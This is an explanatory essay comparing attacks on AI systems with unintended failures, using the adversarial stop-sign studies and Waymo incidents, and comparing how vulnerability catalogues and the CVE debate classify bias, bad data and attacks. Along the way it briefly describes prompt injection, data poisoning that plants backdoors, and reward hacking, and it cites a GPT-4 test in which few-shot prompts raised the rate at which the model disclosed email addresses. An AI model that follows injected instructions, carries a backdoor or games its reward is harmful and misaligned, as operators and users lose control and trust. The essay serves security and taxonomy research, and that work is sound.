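# Attacks and Unintended Failures as Two Kinds of AI Vulnerability

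## How trained models err and how they are attacked

A driverless car can misread a stop sign because someone has put stickers on it, or miss the sign because the wind has knocked it down. The stickers are an attack, an action by an adversary who tries to make a system fail, leak or act against its operator's interests. An adversary can be a person or a group, and causes the failure by choosing inputs, data or access. The fallen sign leads to an unintended failure, a harmful or wrong outcome that no adversary sought. Several public catalogues of AI vulnerabilities list both kinds, although specialists dispute whether a weakness that no attacker can exploit is a vulnerability.

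### Models, data and shift

A model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. Mathematically, it is a function f that maps an input x, such as a camera image, to an output f(x), such as the label "stop sign". The output depends on a large set of internal numbers called parameters. Training repeatedly adjusts the parameters until the outputs on a collection of examples, the training data, are close to the right answers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the model as the engine of an AI system, which also includes other parts such as a user interface or a content filter.

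A model can do well on its training data just by fitting quirks specific to those examples, so developers count its mistakes on a separate test set. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier of US road signs on 4,083 pictures and tested it on 1,387 others. The training pictures covered 17 kinds of sign unevenly, with 500 pictures of stop signs and 70 of right-turn signs. The classifier's accuracy was 91%.

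A score like that holds only for inputs that resemble the test set. When the inputs in use differ from those in training and testing, engineers call it distribution shift. The sign lying flat in the grass is a small case. A much bigger one was a power cut in San Francisco that put out traffic signals and mobile networks. According to Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026), Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had trained its cars to ask remote staff for guidance at a dead traffic light. This works for one dead light, but with a whole section of the city dark, the requests overwhelmed the staff, and many cars stopped and blocked traffic. Allison Drutchas, a Waymo attorney, said that the usual safety redundancy had been counterproductive that day.

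Some unintended failures happen in ordinary conditions. In November 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), cars had slowed or stopped for school buses with flashing red lights or extended stop arms, then driven past. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the street. Waymo had already issued a software fix, but most of the incidents under review happened after the company said that every affected car had it. Nothing in the article suggests an attack, but NHTSA has not yet established the cause, so it is too early to attribute the incidents to distribution shift.

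A language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in response. The prompt may contain a user's question, standing instructions from the company that runs the service, and documents for the model to work on, all in one stretch of text. An agent also makes plans, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings, for example by creating files or using websites, with little or no human oversight. Distribution shift is a particular problem for agents. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) explains that an agent's own actions can change its environment and so create feedback loops. The outside tools it depends on also change over time, and the information in its memory goes out of date.

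### Attacks and the security triad

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The attacker alters the input after the model has been trained and does not change the model.

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what a model learns. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a few hundred malicious documents can be enough to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off.

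In a prompt injection attack, an adversary inserts instructions into the text that a language model processes, so that the model follows them against its operator's wishes. The adversary can type the instructions in directly or plant them in a web page or e-mail that an agent will later open.

Evtimov and colleagues made a physical adversarial example by putting black and white stickers, in a pattern like abstract art, on a real stop sign. Their classifier labelled it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in all 15 photographs of a stationary test and in 28 of 33 video frames from a moving car. The result is from 2017 and concerns classifiers that the researchers had trained themselves, so it is weak evidence about cars on the road. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car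 models. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and method. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers, although an attack worked every time against certain functions. The overall rate is probably low because the commercial software, once it has detected a sign, keeps the detection until the car has passed. Stickers meant to hide the sign must therefore work at every moment when a detection could occur.

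An adversary may not bother with stickers. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, pointed out that anyone can put a bag over a stop sign or knock it over without any knowledge of machine learning, and that designers of self-driving cars already have to cope with missing signs because signs blow over in the wind. The camera records the same image of a fallen sign whether the wind or a vandal knocked it down. Etim (2024), in *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, used this ambiguity in an attack that sticks a tree leaf on the sign, which gives the attacker an excuse because a leaf can also land there by itself.

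Displaced signs can also cause the opposite error. A crash report to NHTSA describes a Waymo car in San Francisco that stopped in October 2023 for a stop sign leaning against a barrier near an intersection. The car had recognised the sign correctly, but the sign was out of place. After the car stopped, it and a pickup truck travelling behind it collided, with no reported injuries.

Security engineers sort the damage from an attack under three headings, called the security triad. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those who should have it. Integrity means that data and outputs are correct and have not been tampered with. Availability means that the service works when people need it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, keeps integrity and availability but replaces confidentiality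 with "privacy", which covers both leaks of training data and theft of information about the model itself.

Misleading stickers violate integrity. Poisoned data can also violate integrity, or it can violate availability by making a model useless to everyone. The institute's index lists prompt injection under all three headings because injected instructions can make a system leak, misreport or stop working. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) lists officially recorded weaknesses of this kind in commercial products, including some that involve an agent's data, as in Copilot Studio, and others that involve the tools it uses, as in GitHub Copilot.

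The triad also fits events without an adversary. The stalled cars in San Francisco, for example, were a loss of availability. But Vassilev and colleagues define all their attack classes by deliberate action, and their taxonomy excludes design flaws that cause failures outside adversarial use, such as inaccuracy.

### Four ways to count errors

The same model can have a low or an alarming error rate, depending on which errors the tester counts. Let y be the right answer for input x, and let P denote probability over the inputs the model receives in use. Testers estimate P from a test set.

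Average error is the share of all inputs that the model gets wrong:

P(f(x) ≠ y)

Error under random noise is the share that it gets wrong after a chance disturbance η, such as grain in a photograph or a slip of the keyboard. Chance picks η without regard to the model:

P(f(x + η) ≠ y)

Worst-group error is the error rate of the group for which the model does worst. The tester divides the inputs into groups g, computes the error within each and keeps the largest:

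max over g of P(f(x) ≠ y | g)

Error under attack is the share of inputs for which some permitted change δ makes the model fail. The limit ε says how large a change the adversary may make:

P(some δ of size at most ε gives f(x + δ) ≠ y)

Average error is the mean of the group errors weighted by group size, so it cannot exceed the worst-group error. Error under attack cannot be lower than average error, because the adversary is allowed to make no change (δ = 0). If the noise never exceeds ε, error under attack is also at least as high as error under noise, because an adversary could deliberately choose any disturbance that chance might produce.

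Suppose a model judges 1,000 people. Group A has 900 members and an error rate of 2%, and group B has 100 members and an error rate of 22%. The model makes 18 mistakes in group A and 22 in group B, so its average error is 4% and its worst-group error is 22%. The average doesn't show that group B, a tenth of the people, suffers more than half of the mistakes. The average also depends on the groups' relative sizes. In a town where the two groups are equally large, the same model would have an average error of 12%.

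Gaps of this size occur in practice. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training data appeared against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 pictures showed a waterbird on land. The classifier had an average error of 2.7% and a worst-group error of 40.0%. When the researchers instead trained for the worst group and stopped early, worst-group error fell to 14.0% and average error rose to 6.8%. These models are old, but the problem persists. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) starts from the same observation for medical data, where the groups are patients for whom doctors ordered different combinations of tests.

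A weakness of worst-group error is that someone must first define the groups. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) notes that disadvantaged groups are hard to define in advance, since a model may fail people who share several traits at once. It proposes searching for the worst result among all subpopulations above a chosen size, whatever their members have in common. Even when the groups are well chosen, the mix of examples within them can change. In the bird task, *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the mix of pictures inside the minority groups, and the worst-group accuracy of one competing training method dropped by about 34.7%.

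Error under attack is harder to measure than the other three. A tester can draw noise at random or count mistakes group by group, but has to search for the worst permitted change. Gilmer and colleagues note that finding it exactly is generally impractical, so testers use approximate searches. If a search misses a harmful change, the model appears safer than it is. By 2018, stronger searches had shown that 18 published defences were less robust than reported, and Vassilev and colleagues still described the same pattern in 2025.

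The limit ε is another problem because real attackers do not have to stay within it. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that steal passwords. The study found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. Their makers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using mathematical optimisation. A low error under attack for tiny changes to pixels would not have shown that the detector could withstand these edits.

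### One failure in a thousand

For a language model the permitted changes are often rewordings of a request. Suppose that one in 1,000 random rewordings makes the model fail, for instance by giving out information that it should withhold. Someone who asks once, with no ill intent, meets the failure 0.1% of the time. An adversary can keep asking. The chance that a single try does not produce the failure is 0.999, and the chance that 1,000 tries all come to nothing is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 0.37. So the adversary succeeds at least once with probability

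1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

or about 63% of the time.

This calculation assumes that the tries are independent, meaning that each has the same 0.1% chance whatever happened in the others. Real tries may not be independent. If the failures all belong to one odd topic, a thousand rewordings of a request on another topic will not trigger any of them. But an adversary who learns from each refusal may need far fewer than a thousand tries. Help Net Security puts the success rate of prompt injection at about 50% when attackers get ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, each would succeed a little under 7% of the time, and a tester who tried only once would probably see nothing wrong.

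Ordinary users can also run into a rare failure through many tries. If a thousand users each ask once, the chance that at least one of them meets the failure is also 63% under the same assumption. But that user may not notice that the answer was wrong, whereas an adversary is looking for the failure and can use it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar contrast for agents between silent failures from distribution shift and targeted exploitation by adversaries.

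Small tests miss rare failures of either kind. If a model fails once in 1,000 requests, a test of 100 random rewordings finds nothing about 90% of the time, yet the model would produce about 1,000 failures in a million requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict failures too rare for a test to catch. They estimated how likely each test request was to produce the unwanted behaviour and found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of requests grows. They used that trend to forecast risks, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis, for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested.

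## How the main catalogues sort AI failures

Catalogues of AI failures supply the names and headings that testers use to report the failures they find. Nearly all of them have a place for attacks, but they differ on demographic bias and dataset deficiency, two problems that often arise without an attacker. Demographic bias means systematically different errors or treatment across groups defined by traits such as sex, age or ethnicity. Dataset deficiency means that training or test data are incomplete, wrongly labelled, outdated or unrepresentative.

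### The Microsoft and Harvard taxonomy

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), written at Microsoft and Harvard, tabulates both attacks and unintended failures. The earlier taxonomies it cites covered only one kind or the other. It defines an intentional failure as one caused by an adversary trying to subvert the system, for instance to get a wrong classification, infer private training data or steal the algorithm. In an unintentional failure, the system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome".

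The phrase "formally correct" fits some of the examples better than others. In one, designers reward a robot only for moving a box across a room, and it knocks over a vase on the way. The robot has done what they rewarded it for. In another, a classifier makes a mistake, mislabeling a photograph because of fog.

The taxonomy lists 11 attacks, and its summary marks seven of them as not violating the traditional technical notion of authorised access. An attacker can alter an input directly, alter it with a physical object such as a printed pair of glasses, or poison data that the system learns from. Carefully chosen queries can reveal private features used in the model (model inversion), show whether a particular record was in the training data (membership inference), copy the model (model stealing) or make it do a task its owner never intended (reprogramming). In each case the attacker uses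 the system much as a customer would, so a record of who had logged in would not distinguish such an attack from ordinary use. In a 2016 experiment, researchers recreated a credit-risk model on the BigML service with 1,150 queries in ten minutes.

The column marks the other four attacks as violations. In two of them, the company that supplies a model recovers its customers' training data or builds in a backdoor. In the other two, an outsider tampers with a model that other people download or exploits ordinary bugs in the software around a model. In their longer notes, however, Siva Kumar and colleagues say that whether a supplier has overstepped may depend on its contract with the customer.

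The list of unintended failures is shorter, with six entries. They include reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way the designers did not want, and side effects, which are damage like the broken vase. Distribution shift is also on the list, as is incomplete testing, which means nobody tried the system in realistic conditions. The example of incomplete testing is the stop sign that the wind has knocked over.

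The last two entries are forms of input sensitivity, in which an input change that should not matter changes the output. Common corruption covers disturbances such as fog, noise, tilting and zooming. Natural adversarial examples are unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. They don't fit neatly among unintended failures, because people find them by searching for inputs on which the model fails, and an adversary can run the same search and submit the results.

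The taxonomy has no entry for demographic bias or dataset deficiency. It covers bad training data only under poisoning, where an attacker is responsible. It mentions face recognition as a system that attackers fool or use to reconstruct people's faces, but never as one that makes more mistakes with some demographic groups than with others. The group may still have thought such problems belonged in the taxonomy, which it called a living document and expected to add to.

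According to Siva Kumar and colleagues, Microsoft used the taxonomy to change how it develops software across the company. Engineers received a guide to threats against machine learning, and the staff who respond to security incidents received a standard way of classifying vulnerabilities. A companion guide from the same month, by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), helps those staff decide which reports need attention. It lists nine threats, all of them attacks, and covers only malicious behaviour that would lead to a security incident or a fix. It therefore leaves out the classifier that fails in fog, which the taxonomy includes.

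### Where bias and data came in

The division into intentional and unintentional failures soon reached advice to the US government. In *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) set out practices they had developed for the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. They referred readers to the 2019 taxonomy for its 11 attacks and repeated four of its six unintended failures. They also added other unintended failures, such as coding errors, badly specified objectives, and unexpected interactions between separately tested AI systems.

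These recommendations do cover bias, but under democratic values and the rule of law. Horvitz and colleagues advise agencies to agree with stakeholders on what fairness means for a given system, and to use tools that look for unwanted bias in data, inferences and recommendations. In the chapter on engineering, they add that developers should ask early whether a system might affect some groups worse than others. They treat machine learning's dependence on training data as contributing to both intentional and unintentional failures.

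The *Taxonomy Library* of the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), an open catalogue of AI failures, puts bias and attacks into a single scheme. Each entry can be viewed in two ways. Auditors use the effect view, whose three domains are security, ethics and performance. Developers use the lifecycle view, which has six stages, from understanding the business problem to deployment.

*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the full grid. Bias is under ethics, with separate entries for fairness between groups and fairness between individuals. Data poisoning and model theft are under security. "Data quality issues" and "data drift", a change in the data over time, are under performance, while "insufficient training data" is under security, next to adversarial examples, in a category called "model bypass". This placement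 makes sense if an attacker can get past a model by using kinds of input that were too rare in its training data, but the same gap also causes errors when nobody is attacking.

One entry concerns a language model that judges whether a text is positive or negative. It produced biased results when given the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in" followed by the name of a country. A Twitter user pointed this out in 2022, mentioning India and Iraq. The entry appears under ethics, as bias and a failure of group fairness, and under the deployment stage. The failure involved no adversary. Krawczyk and colleagues counted 40 vulnerabilities on the website, all from 2022 and 2023, and 10 reports of concrete cases. These are enough to show how the headings work but far too few to estimate how common each kind of failure is.

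In *A Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Taxonomy* (2024), Pispa and Halunen criticised the AVID scheme and proposed another. They questioned, for instance, what the vulnerability is when a model merely lacks an explanation. Their main complaint was that AVID covers only a model's development and leaves out problems that arise after deployment, such as a degrading sensor. This is only partly fair, because the last of AVID's six stages is deployment, and its performance domain includes data drift, which can begin after a model goes into use.

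Their own scheme has three steps. The person filing a vulnerability first chooses the phase of the system's life that it affects:

- Development includes poisoned software libraries and pre-trained models that someone has tampered with.
- Training includes poisoned data and unrepresentative training sets.
- Deployment includes adversarial examples, model inversion and drift in a model that continues to learn.

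An unrepresentative training set belongs under training whether the omissions were accidental or intentional, so intent makes no difference at this step.

The second step is to name the attributes of trustworthy AI that the vulnerability undermines, from a list of seven: accuracy, fairness, privacy, reliability, resiliency, robustness and safety. Demographic bias comes under fairness, and Pispa and Halunen again include both deliberate and unintended bias. Input sensitivity fits under reliability, which they describe as giving similar results for similar inputs. The list follows a 2023 framework from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, which had earlier published a survey of threats to AI, *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020).

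The third step grades the effect of exploiting the vulnerability on a seven-level scale. At the first level the system still performs correctly, at the second it works with reduced capacity, and at the third it stops acting or becomes unavailable. The upper four levels depend on whether the system stays within its normal bounds and whether the attacker can direct what it does. If an attacker can make a self-driving car behave erratically but cannot choose how, the effect is undirected and within bounds, whereas making the car brake on command is a directed effect. At the top level the attacker essentially controls the system and may be able to run other programs on the same machines.

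Pispa and Halunen applied their scheme to an attack that Eykholt and colleagues published in 2018, in which a classifier mistakes an altered stop sign for a speed limit sign. They assigned the attack to deployment, with damage to accuracy and safety. They graded its effect as undirected and within bounds, because a car that makes this mistake will not necessarily speed up. If the same method made a speed limit sign look like a stop sign, they would grade the effect as directed, since the car would most likely brake. A higher level does not always mean a worse outcome. Disabling a car's collision avoidance is on the third level, but it can do much more harm than taking full control of the entertainment system, which is on the seventh.

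The scale suits accidents less well. A model with gaps in its training data may work at reduced capacity, and anyone can record that without assuming an attacker. But the upper four levels describe what an attacker can cause, so they have no obvious meaning for a failure that nobody is exploiting.

### Counting risks by intent

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) compiled risks from other people's catalogues into a database, which is kept at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). By March 2026 it had grown to 1,725 risks from 74 documents. They code each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether it is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Of the 1,725 entries, 1,480 contained enough information to code.

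In the March 2026 version, 35% of the risks are intentional, 35% are unintentional, and 30% are "other", meaning the entry leaves the intent unclear. One such entry covers the trustworthiness and privacy issues that external tools bring to language-model applications, which could arise with or without an attacker.

"Intentional" has a broader meaning here than in the 2019 taxonomy. Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is an unexpected one. Bias that a company deliberately programs into a system is therefore an intentional risk, even though nobody has attacked the system, while bias caused by incomplete training data is unintentional. AI systems can also act intentionally, as can their designers and users, and they do so in 5% of the coded risks after deployment.

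The even split reflects what people chose to write in frameworks, not how often attacks and accidents happen, and a risk that many frameworks repeat is counted many times. Slattery and colleagues have also not tested whether independent coders would classify the entries the same way. Still, frameworks normally cover both kinds. Intentional risks appear in 65 of the 74 documents and unintentional ones in 64.

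A second classification in the same repository sorts by type of harm, and it again mostly separates attacks from unintended failures. Unequal performance across groups falls under discrimination and toxicity, and its description lists biased training data as a cause. Attacks on AI systems fall under privacy and security. Systems that do not work reliably under varying conditions fall under a third domain, which covers safety, failures and limitations.

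### Catalogues that keep the kinds apart

The US standards institute's catalogue, by Vassilev and colleagues, covers only attacks. Its index has headings for violations of availability, integrity and privacy, for attacks on the supply chain, and for misuse of generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content). Each entry has an identifier, and data poisoning of generative models appears under both availability and integrity with the same one, NISTAML.013.

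Anyone using this catalogue also has to describe the attacker's goal, capabilities, access and knowledge of the system, and the stage at which the attack takes place. Most of these details don't apply to an unintended failure, so the catalogue lists bad data as poisoned data and input sensitivity as "evasion", in which an attacker alters an input to get a wrong result. The index has no heading for demographic bias.

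*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) covers both kinds of failure but puts them in different categories. The July 2026 version of the taxonomy, from the AI auditing company Eticas, has 10 categories and 70 subcategories. Security and Misuse covers adversarial examples, data poisoning and model theft. Reliability covers wrong or inconsistent outputs, including those caused by small disturbances to the input. Bias and Fairness is a separate category.

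The Eticas taxonomy has no category for dataset deficiency because it separates risks from their causes. A risk is a harm, such as systematically worse outcomes for a protected group. A mechanism is a concrete way in which that harm appears, such as a service that works less well for some people. Unrepresentative training data are a cause, which an auditor would recommend fixing after finding the harm. Galdon Clavell and colleagues criticise catalogues that put "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of team diversity" in one flat list. However, their distinction is hard to maintain, because they call dataset bias a mechanism and unrepresentative training data a cause, and the two can be the same thing.

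The separation of attacks from other failures has exceptions too. Model inversion is an attack, but it is listed under Privacy and Confidentiality instead of Security and Misuse. So is the leaking of personal data, with or without an adversary. Galdon Clavell and colleagues use published test results for an early version of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, in their worked example. The model was given e-mail addresses in its prompt and asked to reveal them. It did so in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no example of such a disclosure, in 51% after one example and in 84% after three. All three results count towards one grade for one risk, although the last two measure behaviour under increasing adversarial pressure.

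The company also matched its categories with 18 outside frameworks, including China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. TC260, a Chinese standards committee, prepared the original version, which appeared in September 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes it as a toolbox of risks, principles and countermeasures that is not legally binding. Version 2.0 followed a year later. It gives technical recommendations for every stage of a system's life, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

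The Chinese framework sorts risks by their source, not by whether an attacker is involved. Some risks originate in the technology itself, some in its application, and some, called derivative, follow from its wider use. Galdon Clavell and colleagues found close matches in the framework for their categories of bias, privacy and security, but none for reliability. They compared only whole categories because the two schemes are structured so differently. The lack of a match therefore does not prove that the Chinese framework omits unreliable outputs.

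Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, on the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, covers errors and attacks in separate paragraphs. The fourth paragraph is about errors, faults and inconsistencies within a system or its surroundings, as well as feedback loops, in which a system that keeps learning takes in its own biased outputs. The fifth deals with outsiders who try to change how a system behaves by exploiting its vulnerabilities, and it lists data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The word "vulnerabilities" appears only in the paragraph on attacks. Article 10 covers the quality of training data and the search for bias in them. Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that the Act requires "appropriate" levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity without defining how to assess them.

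### The placements side by side

The table shows where nine of these schemes put the four kinds of problem. "No entry" means the scheme has no heading for the problem, although a user might fit it under another heading.

| Scheme | Demographic bias | Bad data | Input sensitivity | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | No entry | Poisoning only | Unintended, or intentional if an attacker alters the input | Intentional failures |
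| Marshall and colleagues | No entry | Poisoning only | Only if an attacker causes it | The whole guide |
| Horvitz and colleagues | Democratic values; engineering requirements | Property behind both kinds of failure; poisoning is intentional | Natural adversarial examples are unintentional | Intentional failures |
| AVID | Ethics | Performance or security | Performance; adversarial examples under security | Security |
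| Pispa and Halunen | Fairness attribute | Training phase | Reliability attribute; adversarial examples in the deployment phase | Any phase, graded by effect and control |
| Slattery and colleagues | Discrimination and toxicity | A cause of unequal performance | Safety, failures and limitations | Privacy and security |
| Vassilev and colleagues | No entry | Poisoning only | Evasion attacks only | The whole catalogue |
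| Galdon Clavell and colleagues | Bias and Fairness | A cause; poisoning under Security and Misuse | Reliability; adversarial examples under Security and Misuse | Mostly Security and Misuse |
| EU AI Act | Article 10; feedback loops in Article 15(4) | Article 10; poisoning in Article 15(5) | Article 15(4); adversarial examples in Article 15(5) | Article 15(5) |

### A driving dataset without night scenes

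Suppose a company trains a car's pedestrian detector only on pictures taken by day, because its camera crew works office hours. The detector scores well in testing because the test pictures come from the same collection. Although nobody intended it to fail, it misses people on the road after dark.

Under the 2019 taxonomy this is an unintended failure, and two of the six entries fit. The change from day to night is a distribution shift, and the lack of a night-time test is incomplete testing. No entry covers the missing pictures, so the report would describe the failure on the road and the gap in the tests but not the gap in the training data.

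In AVID the same case could go under security, as insufficient training data, or under performance, as a data quality issue or poor generalisation to unfamiliar inputs. In the lifecycle view it would probably belong to data preparation. A reader who searched only AVID's security entries would miss the case if it had been filed only under performance.

Pispa and Halunen's scheme is clearer for the first two steps. The vulnerability is an unrepresentative training set in the training phase, and it undermines accuracy and safety. The third step is less certain. The detector still works by day, which suggests reduced capacity, but a car that keeps driving towards a person it has not detected is also acting in an unintended way within its normal bounds.

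For the MIT repository, Slattery and colleagues would code the risk from its description, so different wording could lead to different codes. "Developers omit night scenes from the training data" describes a human cause before deployment. "The detector fails to see pedestrians at night" describes an AI cause after deployment. Both would be coded as unintentional, and both fit the harm domain of safety, failures and limitations.

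An auditor using the Eticas taxonomy would record a Reliability risk, because the outputs are wrong in conditions where the car is supposed to work. The missing scenes would be its cause. If the detector missed people with dark skin more often than others at night, the auditor would record a second finding under Bias and Fairness, with the same cause.

Suppose instead that a saboteur deleted the night scenes before training. The remaining pictures are the same, and so is the detector if training is otherwise identical. But under the 2019 taxonomy the case becomes an intentional failure, classed as a poisoning attack. It moves from Reliability to Security and Misuse in the Eticas taxonomy, and its code for intent changes in the MIT repository. Vassilev and colleagues' catalogue, which had no place for the accident, covers the sabotage. In AVID, data poisoning becomes a possible heading, although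 insufficient training data still describes the result. For Pispa and Halunen, the phase and the damaged attributes stay the same.

An investigator who has only the detector and the remaining pictures cannot tell these two histories apart. AVID's scheme and Pispa and Halunen's both ignore the history at first, so the investigator can file a report under either one straight away. To choose between the intentional and unintentional lists of 2019, the investigator needs evidence from outside the model, such as a log of who deleted which files.

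## What counts as a vulnerability

A pedestrian detector trained without night scenes is dangerous after dark, whether a saboteur deleted the night images or nobody collected them. Specialists disagree on whether this weakness is a vulnerability. Some use the term only for weaknesses that an attacker can exploit, while others also include weaknesses that cause failures in ordinary conditions, such as darkness.

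### Four definitions

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme assigns identifiers to publicly disclosed software vulnerabilities so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. It also authorises other organisations, often the software's suppliers, to assign them. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as a weakness, or a combination of weaknesses, that someone can exploit to damage a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an "explicit or implicit security policy". This part does not mention exploitation, but another rule requires a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access or making the target less available. If the night scenes are missing by accident and the car hits someone, the harm is real,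 but the detector would probably not qualify because nobody has breached the car's security.

Risk managers use a wider definition. SP 800-30, the US standards institute's guide to risk assessment, also describes a vulnerability as a weakness that a threat source could exploit, but its threat sources include human error, equipment failure and natural disasters as well as hostile attackers. ISO/IEC 27005, the international standard on information security risk, similarly classes threats as deliberate, accidental or environmental. In this sense, a flood can "exploit" a basement server room, and darkness could exploit a gap in the training data. Both documents deal with information security rather than road safety, so the definition fits imperfectly here.

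The open catalogue AVID originally defined a vulnerability without reference to a threat, as "a high-level evidence of an AI failure mode", and a report as one example of that vulnerability occurring. It called this "in line with" CVEs, although a CVE requires a security impact and AVID set out to cover unintentional failures as well as attacks. The original wording also confuses a failure mode with the evidence for it, as if the detector's night blindness became a vulnerability only when somebody documented it. AVID's *Database* now gives a working definition that avoids this problem. It defines a vulnerability as a recurring failure mode, which includes the detector's night blindness, and a report as covering one concrete occurrence.

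In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) reserve "vulnerability" for security and propose a second term, "flaw". A flaw is unexpected model behaviour outside the "defined intent and scope" of the model's design. Intent is the model's stated purpose, including its expected performance, and scope is what the model should and should not do, including its known limitations. A flaw need not be exploitable.

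Under this definition, missing a pedestrian at night is a flaw if the detector's maker promised that it would work at night, but a known limitation if the documentation says "daylight only". A developer can therefore have fewer failures counted as flaws by promising less. To guard against this, Cattell and colleagues propose expanding the scope to include common uses that the developer did not foresee and having an independent panel settle disputes.

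### NVIDIA's argument

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that bias and susceptibility to adversarial examples are not vulnerabilities of a model. It sorts the CVEs proposed for models into three groups. Some concern ordinary bugs in the software that loads or serves a model, and these deserve a CVE for that software. Others concern tampering in the supply chain, which NVIDIA would track by other means. The rest concern statistical behaviours of the models themselves, such as bias, memorised training data and errors on adversarial examples. NVIDIA wants developers to deal with these when they design the application around the model.

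For any suggested CVE, NVIDIA proposes asking whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model that an identifier would help users find and fix it. It expects the answer to both questions to be no in almost all cases. Its premises are that a vulnerability breaks a security guarantee, that a model under attack is working as designed, and that a defect shared by all models needs no identifier of its own.

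The premise about security guarantees closely follows the CVE definition, and it excludes most demographic bias. A model that makes more mistakes with women than with men is unfair to women, but nobody has gained access, leaked a secret or stopped a service.

However, the same premise doesn't exclude the other behaviours in NVIDIA's group. A model that recites personal details from its training data to a stranger damages confidentiality, and adversarial examples, such as the stickers on the stop sign, damage integrity. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* summarises a draft European standard that also lists adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks among the matters to address under "AI-specific vulnerabilities". The list also includes "model flaws", so even the draft standard doesn't draw the boundary purely by security.

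NVIDIA's argument therefore depends on its claim that the model is working as designed. It compares the model to a database behind a carelessly built website. If the website passes whatever a visitor types straight to the database, the visitor can type commands that extract other people's data. The database has executed the commands correctly, and the mistake is in the website. NVIDIA argues that a model that misreads an altered stop sign is likewise only applying its parameters as trained, and that the surrounding application should have detected or limited the malicious input.

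A classifier that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign is working "as designed" only in the sense that it computes what its parameters dictate. Every model does that, and a conventional program with a bug also executes its code as written. The mistake is still not what the classifier's designers wanted. Even a product that follows its design can have a vulnerability. Under the CVE rules, insecure default settings count as vulnerabilities, although the product is behaving as its supplier configured it.

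The comparison with the database is more persuasive as an argument about where to make the repair. The website's programmers can solve the problem by keeping visitors' text separate from commands. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the companion catalogue of weakness types, similarly places the weakness behind prompt injection in the product that builds the prompt. But CWE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* also notes that a language model often has no way to tell malicious instructions from legitimate ones. The application's developers can filter inputs and restrict what the model may do, which limits the damage but does not remove the cause.

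In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a US research organisation, identified 31 classes of vulnerability in generative AI systems. Many of these arise from the data, the architecture or the training objective, can persist from one version of a model to the next, and can be only partly patched. They disagree with NVIDIA, which does not call weaknesses with these properties vulnerabilities because it regards CVEs as a way to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses". However, the CVE rules tell authorities to assign an identifier whether or not a fix is available.

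NVIDIA's last premise is that an identifier adds nothing when every model has the defect. In ordinary software, however, the CVE rules still assign one identifier to a shared defect. Products share that identifier if they are vulnerable because they contain the same faulty code or rely on a specification that nobody can use securely.

NVIDIA can reasonably reply that these rules apply only after someone has decided that a vulnerability exists, and that each record must name at least one affected product. A record that named every image classifier would not help a user decide what to update. A general description in CWE would be more useful.

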